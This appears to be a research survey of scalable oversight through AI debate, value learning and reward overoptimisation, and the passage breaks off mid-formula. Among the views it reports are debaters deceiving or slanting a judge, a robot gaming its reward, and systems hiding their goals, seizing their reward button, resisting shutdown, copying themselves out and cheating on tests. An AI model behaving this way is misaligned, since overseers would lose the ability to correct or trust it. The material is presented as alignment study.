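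Irving and colleagues worry that training AI systems to be convincing could teach them to deceive, but point out that nobody tells either debater to lie. Both may defend the same answer, and a debater that misleads the judge gives its opponent a way to win. They think rewarding both debaters for seeming honest would be worse, because the two could then agree on the same lie.

### From checking an answer to judging a debate

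Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. A program runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program $H$ and ask which questions it can settle with different kinds of help.

| What the judge does | Formula | Class | Comparable training method |
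|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question $q$ alone | $H(q)$ | P | Supervised learning |
| Checks a proposed answer $x$ | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP | RL |
| Checks $x$ after hearing one objection $y$ | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P | A game with two rounds |
| Judges a debate of polynomial length | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \exists x_2 \ldots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE | Debate |

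The symbol $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". In the NP row, the judge could not find the answer but can recognise it, as with a finished sudoku or the robot's backflip. In the next row, the first debater wins if it can make a statement $x$ that survives every reply $y$. Longer debates add replies. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

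Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle such a question. There are 25 primes up to 100, 15 in the lower half and 10 in the upper half. Suppose a debater claims there are 27. It must also say how many are in each half, and the two numbers must add up to 27, so at least one of them is wrong. If it gives the correct 15 for the lower half, it has to claim 12 for the upper half. Its opponent points to the upper half, and the debater has to split that claim in the same way.

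| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Number claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 27 |
| 51–100 | 10 | 12 |
| 76–100 | 4 | 6 |
| 89–100 | 2 | 4 |
| 95–100 | 1 | 3 |
| 98–100 | 0 | 2 |
| 98–99 | 0 | 1 |
| 99 | 0 | 1 |

After seven splits, the debater is claiming that 99 is prime. The judge divides 99 by 3 and gives the win to the opponent. The judge only has to check that each pair of claims adds up and test one number. A debater that starts with 25 can give the true count at every split, so its opponent has no false claim to point to. A debate about the primes up to a billion would take only about 30 splits.

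This argument limits only what the judge can compute. The opponent has to know the true count in each half, and the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues therefore call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Recognising a digit from six pixels

Irving and colleagues tried a small version of the game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Both debaters saw the whole image, and one defended the true digit while the other defended a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels and could not lie about them. The judge, a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels, saw only the pixels they revealed.

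| Condition | Accuracy with 4 pixels | Accuracy with 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate in which the liar can change its claim | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate in which the liar names its digit at the start | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% overstates what the debaters' choice of pixels contributed. With random pixels, the judge chose among ten digits. In the final row it compared only two, although the liar could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. The middle row is a closer comparison, because the judge chose among all ten and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. There, accuracy with six pixels still rose by 15 percentage points, even though the liar chose half of them.

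When the dishonest debater won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules let debaters reveal only pixels that formed part of the digit, so the honest debater could not expose the lie by pointing to a gap where an 8 would have had a line.

The debaters chose their pixels by tree search, with full access to the judge's network, so the experiment shows that strong play favoured honesty with this judge, but not that training would find such play. Irving and colleagues also played an informal version with people, who argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog and could reveal one pixel. They found lying extremely difficult. For example, if a liar says a cat's green eye is a blade of grass, the opponent can reply that the green would then continue above or below that spot. Later researchers have tested debate on text, code and logic problems, with both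 people and language models as judges.

### Human judges

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) also describes a Go match as a debate, where each move amounts to the claim "my strategy is the better one". The more convincing side in Go is always right, because the score decides the winner, but in a debate about restaurants or immigration policy, a misleading argument may win.

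People are prone to *belief bias*, the tendency to accept weak arguments for conclusions they already believe. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, selecting or training better ones, and limiting debate to questions that people judge well. Voting would not correct a prejudice that all the judges shared. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) does not settle how much this matters, because the judges in that experiment began without strong opinions.

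Even an unbiased judge may not have time to hear every relevant fact. Kovařík and Carey study an ideal judge who draws the right conclusion from whatever the debaters reveal but can take in only a limited number of facts. If each debater can reveal as many facts as the answer depends on, the honest debater wins by revealing them all. If they can reveal fewer, the honest debater is not guaranteed to win. Suppose the question is whether three tossed coins show an odd number of heads, and each debater can reveal one coin. Whichever two coins the judge sees, the answer still depends on the third, so the judge has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

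Irving and colleagues would let a debater state a summary, such as "the first two coins show an odd number of heads", and let the opponent challenge any part of it. This is why the debate about primes does not have to cover all 100 numbers. The method works when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition. Irving and colleagues are less sure that it works for evidence that people weigh by intuition, or for arguments that depend on concepts the judge does not understand.

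People also make mistakes in simple checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a person who checks the claims of one AI system with no opponent. Each further check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but gives the person another chance to reject a true one. For example, each check might catch a false claim half the time but reject a true one 5% of the time.

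| Number of checks | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | 3% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% |

An opponent that has found the flaw can avoid this trade-off by pointing the judge to it, so one careful check is enough.

### Obfuscated arguments

Sometimes, though, the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this *obfuscated arguments problem* with the question of whether a very large number is prime. Suppose the number is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that it is not prime, but does not reveal its factors.

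A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these ten claims is false. The opponent can't identify a false one without finding a factor, which no known method can do in a reasonable time for numbers of this size. RSA encryption relies on this difficulty. If the opponent guesses, the liar divides the chosen range again. The guesses will almost certainly lead to a number that is not a factor, so the judge checks it and finds that the liar was right about that number.

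The liar does not know where the flaw is either. In Go, a player who has made a bad move still has to find good moves afterwards, but this liar only has to keep dividing. The judge can't just accept the complaint that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about any long, correct argument. Here the opponent could show the judge the Miller–Rabin test, but other questions may have no such shortcut. Obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in earlier debate experiments, which the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020.

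### Doubly-efficient debate

One solution is to make the debater write out its whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts a long legal contract. One debater sets out every step of the reasoning behind the contract, the other can point to a step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. The number of sentences the person reads does not grow with the length of the contract.

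The dishonest debater must now show the support for any large claim it relies on. Each step is small enough to check, so the opponent can find a bad one by going through them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computation. The method is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

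The proof assumes that the debater can produce reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time, so it does not cover a system that reaches the right answer but cannot explain how. Writing out all of that reasoning also takes a lot of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation* points out that a model writing software would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, and answer every plausible criticism in advance.

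Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a second version for human judgements that vary. At each step, the debater states the probability that a person would say yes, and the two debaters then draw a random number together to decide whether the answer is yes. This prevents a dishonest debater from choosing a series of lucky answers that are each plausible but almost impossible in combination. Irving and colleagues had left this problem open. If the opponent disputes a probability, the judge collects many human answers to that one question and compares them with the stated probability.

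This version also assumes that small errors in the probabilities of single steps have only a limited effect on the final result. The number of human answers needed stays the same however long the argument is, but it can be large. With the constants used to present the method in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), one dispute takes roughly 20 million answers even in a mild case. Those constants are meant to make the proof work, and a practical version would need far smaller ones.

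Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the dispute is about a computation of a million simple logical operations. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other points to one that is wrong. Identifying that operation takes about 20 bits. The judge reads those bits and three more, which give the operation's result and its two inputs.

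They prove that for any question a debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. For a question of a million bits, they put this at around 20 bits, which is close to the minimum. Their bound rises to about 43 bits if judging the debate takes a trillion operations. Both numbers are tiny compared with the length of the transcript. But they again assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether debates between real language models would need so little reading.

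### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation* describes a different approach that does not require writing out the whole argument. One debater, the *prover*, gives an answer and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to identify which one is false. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The debaters split that subclaim in the same way and repeat the process until they reach one that a person can judge.

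The prover earns a first reward if the estimator's opening probability favours the prover's answer. After that, it gains only by correctly saying whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low, and it gains more for larger errors. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator says that exactly one is false and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Since the main claim needs all ten, its probability is zero. The prover has to pick a subclaim and say which way the 90% is wrong. If it says "too low" and a person checks the subclaim, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

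$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

Saying "too high" also gains nothing on average, so a prover that cannot find the flaw in its own argument can't benefit from hiding it.

This protection can count against an honest prover. If all ten subclaims are true, a dishonest estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true and say that exactly one is false. This makes a true claim look certainly false, though the estimate for each subclaim is off by only 0.1. To limit this, the method needs arguments that do not depend on every part being exactly right. An argument is *$\rho$-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a $\rho$ of 10.

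Many arguments from evidence are more stable. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning this majority would take serious flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies. If each favourable study has a 1% chance of being flawed, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. So $\rho$ is 4, however many studies there are.

The rewards grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so an honest prover can make up for earlier losses when a person finally judges a subclaim. An honest prover can win against any estimator, assuming the prover has at least one stable argument and can answer every subquestion that argument raises. Even when these assumptions fail, an honest estimator can avoid losing on average to a dishonest prover. The method then rejects some true claims whose only supporting arguments are unstable, but it does not reward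 false claims.

The guarantees have practical drawbacks. An honest prover's expected reward is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels of splitting. With a $\rho$ of 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1/256, which is a weak training signal. The proof allows the estimator eight times as much computing power for each extra subclaim in a split, so ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a billion. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. The July 2026 revision corrects the error.

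### True but slanted evidence

Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can win with the right answer while also influencing the judge's other beliefs. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is, using evidence chosen to suggest that poor maintenance is to blame. Everything the debater says may be true, which leaves the opponent with no false claim to refute.

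They study this in the version of doubly-efficient debate for judgements that vary. A debater can hint at something by stating each probability slightly too high or too low. In the same mild case as before, a shift of up to about 0.04 percentage points hardly changes its chance of winning, given the constants in their proof. The information in these shifts adds up over the debate, but for shifts this small their bound guarantees a substantial leak only after millions of steps. A debater that chooses which photographs of the bridge to show might need far fewer steps.

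As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge the average error over a run of recent steps. Random errors mostly cancel out over many steps, which makes a persistent slant easier to detect. A run four times as long can expose a slant half as large, but the judge has to check more steps. Their theorem measures how much the debate reveals about the second question, and that information may be true. They mention steering a judge towards a chosen belief as a related aim, but do not analyse it.

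### Facts that debaters have to learn

The proofs about debate mostly assume that AI systems surpass people by computing more. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think AI systems are more likely to surpass people by learning facts about the world that people have not learned. In that case, a debater can't work out the winning argument from the question alone. It has to learn from past verdicts which arguments lead to the truth, without ever seeing the true answer.

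In one of their examples, the debaters argue the same question repeatedly. It has two possible answers, and a debater can support its answer with either of two arguments. One argument leads the judge to the true answer whatever the opponent replies, but with the other, the verdict depends on the reply. The debaters do not know which is which. One time in four, the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. If its opponent then gives a reply that supports the wrong answer, the judge accepts that answer, and the first debater has no reason ever to change.

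An opponent that only tries to limit its worst-case losses may well reply like this, because in the worst case it loses every round whatever it says. Lechner and colleagues fix this by penalising the opponent only for losing rounds it could have won. This reduces the expected number of mistakes from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total.

In another example, debaters with this improved objective can still be wrong half the time, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that cooperation deserves more attention in training. But their cooperating debaters both aim to reduce mistakes, and Irving and colleagues made the debaters opponents because they could not assume that debaters would have that aim.

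Occasional wrong verdicts can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the best methods make about one extra mistake for each wrong label in the long run. Lechner and colleagues construct tasks for debate in which the number of mistakes grows with the product of two numbers, the wrong verdicts and the mistakes that learning would take with a perfect judge. If a task takes 20 mistakes to learn with a perfect judge, 100 wrong verdicts could lead to on the order of 2,000 mistakes. This holds even when the debaters cooperate, though in that case one method keeps the expected number of mistakes within 16 times that product.

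## The view that a clear reward leaves the question of values open

A debate might settle every factual question about two transit systems and still leave the judge to weigh reliability against cost. In Go, the rule for winning fully defines the goal, but nobody has written such a rule for what people want from a city or an assistant. Somebody has to choose a measure, and a more skilful system will only score higher on the measure they choose.

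*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this view with a vacuum-cleaning robot from a well-known AI textbook. The robot earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt, so it can earn the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Better training would make the robot faster at this without making the floor any cleaner. The paper also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that people had better be quite sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

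One response is *value learning*, which means inferring what people want from what they do, say or choose.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary RL looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), a problem the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, uses measurements of how somebody behaves over time to determine the reward function that the behaviour optimises. A system that knows the reward can do better than the person it watched, which pure imitation does not allow. If it works out that a driver wants to get home quickly without frightening the passengers, it can look for a route the driver never thought of.

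The difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. If every outcome were worth the same, for example, any behaviour at all would be optimal. IRL methods therefore add assumptions about how people choose. A common one is that people are *noisily rational*, so they pick better actions more often, but not always. If $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the person, the probability of choosing it is

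$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}}$$

With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. It works when mistakes are random, but people also repeat the same mistake. Suppose someone who wants to give up smoking still smokes on nine evenings out of ten. According to the formula, smoking is worth log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 points, more to them than not smoking. Watching them for another year would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

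A learner can also mistake a means for an end. Chess players protect their queen because it helps them win. A system that watched them and treated the queen's safety as a goal in itself might keep the queen even when sacrificing it would win the game.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot should not adopt the reward it infers as its own. A robot that watches somebody in the morning can learn that the person wants coffee, but it should then want the person to get coffee rather than want coffee for itself.

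In what researchers now usually call an *assistance game*, a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a number $\theta$ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of $\theta$ and revises these as it watches the human act. Since the reward depends on a goal the robot does not know, the robot gains by learning about the goal, and the human gains by teaching the robot.

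In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1 - \theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A person working alone would make two paperclips. The robot would conclude that $\theta$ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips. But if both understand that making one of each means the person values them about equally, the person can do that instead. This gives up a tiny amount of value, but it leads the robot to make 50 of each, which is worth more to the person than 90 paperclips.

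| What the person does | Person makes | Robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as if alone | 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 47.8 |
| Teaches | 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |

IRL assumes that the person is doing the task as efficiently as possible, so it has no place for this kind of teaching.

Uncertainty about the goal can also make a robot more careful. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a robot that loses confidence in its reading of the situation and typically chooses not to act. AlphaZero never holds back for this reason, because the rules of the game define what counts as winning. The protection can fail if the robot's starting probabilities leave out what the person wants, since further evidence can then make the robot confident in a wrong answer.

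The game also assumes that the human knows $\theta$, which seems reasonable for coffee but not for the design of a city. A city also has many residents. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different wishes, and uses results from voting theory to argue that people may mislead it. If the robot adds up everyone's payoffs, a resident who slightly prefers a park to a library could behave as if the library were worthless. This resident would have to stop using the library while the robot was watching, and the paper examines how much that kind of loss discourages people from misleading the robot.

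### One losing move and two opposite goals

A chess player who makes a losing move may have wanted to win and made a mistake, or may have wanted to lose and chosen well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that no amount of observed behavior can settle such questions without extra assumptions.

They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which contains all of the person's skill, reasoning and bias. The planner turns the reward into a policy:

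$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only $\pi$. Any reward function can be combined with some planner to give that policy, because a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the reward was. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function at all. For a chess player, the possible explanations include these:

| What the player wants | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Usually finds good moves but sometimes makes mistakes |
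| To lose | Tends to pick moves that work against this goal |
| Nothing | Would make the same moves whatever the goal |
| To make exactly these moves | Always takes the move with the highest immediate reward |

More games would not help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A machine cannot avoid the problem by playing safe, either. Its *regret* is the difference between the value it achieves and the best value it could have achieved. For any policy, there is some reward function under which the machine's regret is at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose one button is worth 1 and another is worth −1, and the machine cannot tell which is which. Pressing the wrong one gives a regret of 2. Flipping a coin reduces the expected regret to 1, and no other policy can guarantee less.

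Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A program for the player who wants nothing needs little more than the policy itself. A program for the player who wants to lose is about as long as one for the player who wants to win, because it only reverses the sign of both the goal and the planner.

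The explanation people would accept is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to include the details of human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to give the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. Their proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right answer is very short.

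Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that value learning is hopeless. People regularly judge one another's goals and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and a machine would have to get some of them from something other than observed behaviour.

Russell has questioned how much the result matters in practice. He pointed to a game that Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won against Deep Blue in 1997, and argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose Kasparov had been trying to lose and had failed. In *Large language models can provide normative assumptions*, Armstrong agrees about Kasparov but describes games against his own young daughter in which he did try to lose, without making it obvious, and sometimes failed. An observer can easily tell the two cases apart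 by knowing about the $700,000 prize in one and the child in the other, but the moves alone don't contain that information.

### Human error with unlimited data

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*. In this problem, a machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He thinks even this problem remains wide open.

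A perfect model of a person predicts their mistakes too, so a machine that acts on the model will do exactly what the person does. To do better, it has to separate the person's mistakes from the behaviour it should keep. Christiano therefore considers the model of human error "the main affair". Researchers cannot tell from a model's predictive accuracy whether it has separated the two correctly, because two models can make identical predictions but classify different actions as mistakes.

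In chess, a move is a mistake if it makes winning less likely. But if a city planner keeps widening roads, there is no similar rule for deciding whether she underestimates railways or simply likes cars. Christiano accepts that simple models of human error have been good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company, and he expects a full account of human error to be about as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour.

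Better assumptions make some progress possible. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues present a system that infers people's goals, even from failed plans, by assuming that people plan a little, act, and then plan again. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the assumption about planning supplies information that behaviour alone cannot. It suggests that modest assumptions can be enough to infer goals when people's mistakes are of a known kind.

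### What the rater believes

Behaviour also depends on what a person thinks is true. In *Poker example*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Alice must decide whether to fold or call, which means matching Bob's bet so that both show their cards. She may want to win money, or she may want Bob to win so that he will be in a good mood later in the evening.

| Alice's goal | She thinks her hand is better | She thinks Bob's hand is better |
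|---|---|---|
| To win money | Call | Fold |
| To let Bob win | Fold | Call |

If Alice calls, an observer can rule out two of the four combinations but still doesn't know what she wants or what she believes.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, apply this idea to human feedback. In an early experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. The usual method treats a high rating as approval of what the hand did. Lang and Forré would treat it as approval of what the raters believed the hand did. They write the rating of an observation $o$ as

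$$G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

where $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the rater believes that feature $\omega$ is present, and $R_\omega$ is how much the rater values it.

Suppose raters care whether the hand grasps the ball and whether the hand moves fast. They give 5 points to a video in which they believe they saw a fast grasp. Together the two features are worth 5, but this rating doesn't show how much each contributes. If they give 3 points to what they believe is a slow grasp, then grasping is worth 3 and speed 2. Once the system has data showing that the hand in the first video never touched the ball, it can lower the value of that behaviour from 5 to 2. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the raters' beliefs vary enough across observations to separate the features that matter.

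This could correct errors that all the raters share, which taking more votes cannot do. But it requires an accurate model of what the raters believe. A high rating for the hand in front of the ball could also come from raters who saw where the hand was and liked it there, just as Alice's call fits two motives. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can model human beliefs exactly. They show that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one could, and they propose building it from the internal representations of large AI models. The work is theoretical, and no experiments have yet tested whether this would succeed.

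### Rewards and motives

Yudkowsky has long argued that rewards from people work only while the system cannot outwit those people. If a person rewards an AI system by pressing a button whenever it does something good, a weak system can earn presses most easily by behaving well. As the system becomes more capable, it gains a reason to hide any difference between its goals and the person's, and to claim that the button has taught it to be moral. A powerful enough system could take over the button. The person would see good behaviour until then, so success with weaker systems is poor evidence about stronger ones.

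He makes a related point using the example of a system that learns to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people. Its training data contain no microscopic smiley faces, so nothing ensures that the system will reject them. If its goal is to produce more of whatever it recognises as happiness, it might make enormous numbers of these faces. Developers could add the faces to the data, labelled as not happiness, but they would also have to anticipate every other strange case.

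Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues similarly against using Silver and Sutton's measured outcomes as rewards. A fitness assistant could increase the number of recorded steps by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. A much more powerful assistant could force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off. A system meant to help someone learn Spanish over five years could steal money to pay for tutors or bribe whoever ran the exam.

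Silver and Sutton would let users' feedback change how the reward combines different measurements. Byrnes replies that a system could manipulate the feedback too. He also argues that every combination of measurements would be dangerous if a sufficiently capable system maximised it, so choosing among them more carefully would not help.

Byrnes agrees that developers can usually fix such problems today by watching what a system does, changing the reward and training it again. He expects this to keep working for a while, but to fail once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions. Silver and Sutton answer the paperclip problem by saying that people would change the reward at the first signs of trouble, which requires those signs to be visible.

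Even a perfect reward might not be enough. A system that plans ahead judges its plans with a learned estimate of how good they are, as AlphaZero does with $v$, and that estimate may be wrong for plans unlike any it has tried. In Go, the system loses one game through such a mistake, and the result then corrects the estimate. If the mistake leads the system to copy itself onto outside computers, the correction comes too late. Byrnes calls this kind of error *goal misgeneralisation*.

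Byrnes also distinguishes knowing what people want from caring about it. A person can see that Ahmed is queuing for ice cream without wanting any themselves. Most people do care about others, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives, but he says nobody yet knows how to write those drives as a reward function.

*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* rejects the idea that RL produces systems that try to maximise reward, and blames it for thousands of hours of misdirected research. Rewards change a system's parameters after it has acted, and the system need not come to want them. An assistant that never tried the paint shaker would never have been rewarded for using it. This weakens the prediction that a capable system will try to seize control of its own reward. It weakens the argument from goal misgeneralisation less, because there the system pursues something other than the reward.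 Models' cheating on software tests is evidence that training can reinforce unintended behaviour, which is a weaker claim than that they want reward for its own sake.

### Narrow goals and correction

People may not need to convey all of their values at once. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano contrasts two kinds of system. An ambitious system would learn what a person wants over the very long term and could keep pursuing it after the person died. A narrow one would learn only the person's immediate goals, such as scheduling an appointment.

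Christiano thinks the narrow approach can achieve more than it first appears to. He notes in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* that people have clear intermediate goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems and better understanding what they want. A system that learned these goals could use all its ability to pursue them while people worked out what else they want.

The successes described so far mostly support the narrow approach. Raters taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without a theory of human values, but they could see every failed landing. Whether a user is in control of an AI system is harder to judge, since a system that had learned to keep the user feeling in control might look the same. Intermediate goals also depend on circumstances. People want dollars because they can spend them, and a system that had learned only that people want dollars might keep collecting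 them after they became worthless.

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* recommends limiting AI systems to behaviour that people feel competent to judge, instead of aiming for systems that could run a company. The post also argues that the case for AI-assisted oversight is circular, because developers would call a new system safe on the grounds that a safe assistant had helped them check it. Nobody has yet shown how to build the first safe assistant, so Leike and colleagues' argument by induction lacks a base case.

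According to a reply to the post, developers would go on building smarter models anyway, and if they could train these models only on external signals from the world, the models would become increasingly good at predicting and manipulating whatever the signals measured. The reply argues that it would be better to stop developers from creating systems smart enough to take over than to discourage research on how to supervise them. This argument also directly challenges the view that measured outcomes should replace human ratings.

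### What language models know about values

Language models may already contain many of the assumptions that cannot be inferred from behaviour. Armstrong tested this by asking GPT-3 whether Kasparov, who had just made a weak queen move, really wanted to win. When the opponent was Deep Blue and the prize was $700,000, GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. When the opponent was a young daughter he was trying to encourage, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. The move was the same both times, so the difference came from the context and from what GPT-3 had learned about people.

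A few questions to an early model are only an illustration, and *Large language models can provide normative assumptions* adds two cautions. The model works with descriptions, so developers would have to make sure that it uses words such as "human" and "flourishing" in the same sense as people do. The model would also have to extend those ideas sensibly to situations nobody has yet described.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett takes GPT-4 as evidence that values are easier to specify than some researchers at MIRI had thought. He claims that developers now have something close to a usable function for rating outcomes, because they can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask how good it is. He stresses that he is not accusing the MIRI researchers of believing that AI systems would fail to understand human values.

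Critics reply that the hard part was always making a system care about human values. The two sides also mean different things by that term. GPT-4 can report human values well if they are what people say when asked, but if they are what people would want after learning and thinking much more, nobody has the answers needed to check GPT-4's version.

*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* goes further and argues that GPT-4's apparently ethical behaviour is probably genuine. Barnett grants that the model could be hiding other motives, but finds it simpler to suppose that its training generalised in the natural way. He adds that this doesn't imply smarter-than-human systems will be easy to align.

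Byrnes partly agrees about today's models. They learn by predicting human text and so inherit human tendencies, including kindness, which gives him some optimism. He expects this advantage to shrink as more of a system's abilities come from RL. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that a future kind of AI will learn from rewards written in code instead of natural language, and that AI help with oversight is unlikely to solve the problem. His disagreement with Barnett is therefore partly about which training methods will matter. DeepSeek-R1 falls between the two cases because it learned from both human text and checkable rewards.

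Developers can also use a language model's judgement of what people value as the reward for training another model. That judgement is a proxy, and RL can exploit it as it does other reward models.

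## How much optimisation a score withstands

Karpathy expected RL to exploit any reward model fitted to human opinions, and DeepSeek avoided such models when it trained R1-Zero to reason. Both put more trust in results that a program can check. Whether they were right depends on how far training can raise each kind of score before higher scores stop meaning better results.

### A reward model in place of people

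To observe overoptimisation, researchers need a more reliable score to compare with the one used in training. Collecting that score from people would be expensive, because plotting how it changes with optimisation takes many measurements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised a language model against these proxies. The gold score shows how the simulated people would have rated the result.

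They optimised with either RL or *best-of-n* sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged.

They measured how far either method had moved from the initial policy with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

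The fraction divides the new policy's probability of giving an answer $y$ by the initial policy's, and the formula averages the logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's answers. If training changes nothing, the divergence is 0. If the initial policy was equally likely to give any of four answers and the new one always gives the same one, the divergence is log 4, or 1.39. The divergence for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9. Gao and colleagues define the distance $d$ as the square root of the divergence, which is 2.4 in this case.

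They found that the gold score $R$ follows a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

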